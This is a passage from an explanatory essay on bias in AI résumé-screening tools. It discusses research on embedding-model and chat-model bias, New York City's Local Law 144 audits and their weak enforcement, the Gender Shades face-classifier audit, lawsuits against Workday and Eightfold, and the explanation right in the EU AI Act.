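The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and the recruiter sees the highest-scoring résumés first. The applicant's name is part of the text, so it can slightly change the score. If 300 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.82, a change of 0.005 moves one of them past about 75 others.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models. They put names typical of Black and white men and women on more than 500 real résumés and matched them with job advertisements in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in only 11.1%. These percentages measure how often the models preferred a group, not how strongly they preferred it.

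*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen chat models answered "yes" rather than "no" to résumés from men and from women. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest well-known model in the test, favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. In pairs of one man and one woman, it accepted only the man 1,750 times and only the woman 827 times. These figures imply about 48,000 pairs in all, most with the same answer for both applicants. It was also the only model that favoured white applicants. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and two models showed no gender gap. The paper suggests that the training meant to make models behave well has shifted their preferences towards women and minorities together.

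A comparison between groups can also miss a penalty that falls on all of them. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name than when it had no name. Tests that only swap names would miss the bias against African American English that Törnberg found. The hiring software an employer uses may add its own instructions and cut-offs to a model, so none of these tests shows how a particular employer treats applicants.

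### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets that standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law doesn't apply if a recruiter gives the score and an interview equal weight.

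A covered employer must make sure an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the vendor may arrange the audit but is not responsible for it. The employer must post a summary with the number of applicants in each group, each group's selection or scoring rate, and the source of the data.

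Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool, and of which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must also let applicants request another selection process, but the employer can usually refuse. Applicants can ask what type of data the employer collects and where it comes from, but the law gives them no right to see their own score or learn why the tool ranked them low.

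### The impact ratio

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The impact ratio for women is 0.470 / 0.480, or about 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for each ethnic group and for each combination of ethnicity and sex. Three of the 14 combinations in the example look like this:

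| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In the city's own example, only the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8. That ratio means little because only 17 of them applied, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could lawfully omit these women, who make up 0.7%.

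The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers that the law requires no specific action on audit results, even when a ratio is low, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the ratio leaves out

A tool can have a good impact ratio and still be useless. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 in each group could do the job well. A tool that picks the 40 capable men and 40 of the incapable women has an impact ratio of 1.0, even though it rejects every capable woman. The audit need not check whether the score predicts job performance, so it does not establish the tool's construct validity. A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unfair either, because the tool may be measuring a skill the job requires.

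For tools that give scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. Employers often choose from a much smaller group at the top. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women are selected a quarter as often as men.

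Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. The city forbids auditors to fill such gaps by guessing, so those people drop out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that all *x* unknown applicants belonged to one group, with *a* known applicants of whom *s* were selected:

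*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The city's example has 250 applicants whose demographic category is unknown. Under the extreme assumption that they were all Black men, the impact ratio for Black men could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.39, instead of the reported 0.81. If Black men made up the same share of the unknown applicants as of the known ones, about 22 people, the range would still be 0.73 to 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% under the milder one.

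Employers can share an audit that pools results from several companies, so a reader often can't tell how much of the data came from a particular employer. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. Some auditors had used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to give every group a similar rate, whatever the real tool does.

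Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, an unfavorable result that would give a reader who found the audit a reason to ask questions.

### Few audits and little enforcement

Audits were hard to find in *Null Compliance* (2024), a study in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour per employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

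Employers that published no audit had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover how they used it. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The law could require one employer to publish an audit but not another that uses the same program and gives its score less weight.

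Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit. A suit might cost the employer far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. Auditors said in interviews for a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

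Nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits, and a full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. The small number of low ratios is therefore weaker evidence of selective publication than it seems, though the auditors' accounts are still some evidence of it.

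In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same companies.

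The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, it directed only three to the right place. The city also asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. It has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, says DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI conducts such audits itself, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

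Some employers changed their practices, including one that told the researchers it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. The researchers consider this kind of internal rethinking the law's most likely benefit, but whether it helps applicants depends on the people who read the résumés instead, whose biases no audit covers.

### Face classifiers after a public audit

Much clearer improvements followed an earlier audit of software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products did worst on women with darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

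| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which had faced no such publicity, had much higher error rates than Microsoft and Megvii. This suggests that the audit made a difference but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos at the time of the first audit. The named companies may also have been improving their products already.

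Buolamwini and Gebru's audit put pressure on the companies that could retrain the software, whereas New York's law puts its duties on employers, who usually rent a tool and can't change the model. The researchers also chose the photographs themselves and used the same ones for every company, so the results were comparable and no company could pick favourable data. Journalists covered the findings widely, and customers could see which product was worst. In New York, a job seeker has to find a PDF on an employer's website, and the next year's audit may replace it at the same address.

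Once a company knows what a fixed test contains, it can improve on that kind of material and little else. Official portraits are well lit and face the camera, so better results on them don't guarantee better results on ordinary snapshots. The test also covered only guessing gender, so it did not show whether the companies' other face software, such as programs that identify suspects for the police, had become more accurate for the same women. Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that companies may fix only the task an audit examines.

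Someone could build a similar test for résumé software, using matched résumés that differ in name, dialect or age, and publish each vendor's results. Researchers already do this with general language models. But an outsider usually can't send test résumés to an employer's ranking tool and see the scores. A law could require vendors to allow this, and could keep part of the test secret and change it each year so that vendors couldn't prepare for it. Such a test would be more useful to applicants than the present audits, even if vendors never published any code.

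### Lawsuits by rejected applicants

Derek Mobley has sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him. His main claim is age discrimination, which New York's audits don't cover. The claim relies on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended that.

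In May 2025 a federal court in California let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over forty who choose to join. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that the decision is preliminary and that Workday can challenge it after both sides exchange evidence. HR Dive reports that Workday has argued that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and that two federal appeals courts elsewhere agree. The California court rejected that argument. In June 2026 it also let claims under California law proceed, and in July it refused to let Workday appeal early on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

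None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a court hearing a motion to dismiss asks whether there would be a valid claim if everything in the complaint were true. The case could still reveal more than a published audit, because a court can order Workday to hand over evidence that it would never publish. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private suits now matter more because a low impact ratio is less likely to bring a federal investigation.

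In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI to gain access to their own files. The company allegedly scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. They argue that this score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law that lets people see and dispute their credit records. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that they accuse Eightfold of collecting data from social media and giving applicants no chance to correct mistakes. "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue," Kistler told the New York Times, as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026).

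The case has moved to federal court, where Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it in April. The company says it only supplies software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). If so, it would not be a reporting agency and the act would not apply. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could get errors in their files corrected, such as the wrong last job, but they would have much less to dispute if the file was accurate and the score was poor.

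### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes recruitment software. The employer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation can apply even if a person made the final choice, whereas CK's right against Dun & Bradstreet depended on a fully automated decision.

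It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 took effect. The act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that, a European Union law known as the AI Omnibus postponed part of it. For recruitment systems, the law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper the right has applied since August 2026.

In practice, an applicant may struggle to use the right to an explanation before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out. An employer could argue that no recruitment tool legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The postponed sections also include the vendor's duty to give employers the information they need to explain a result. An applicant who asks in January 2027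 why a program ranked their résumé low could therefore be entitled to an explanation that the employer lacks the information to give.
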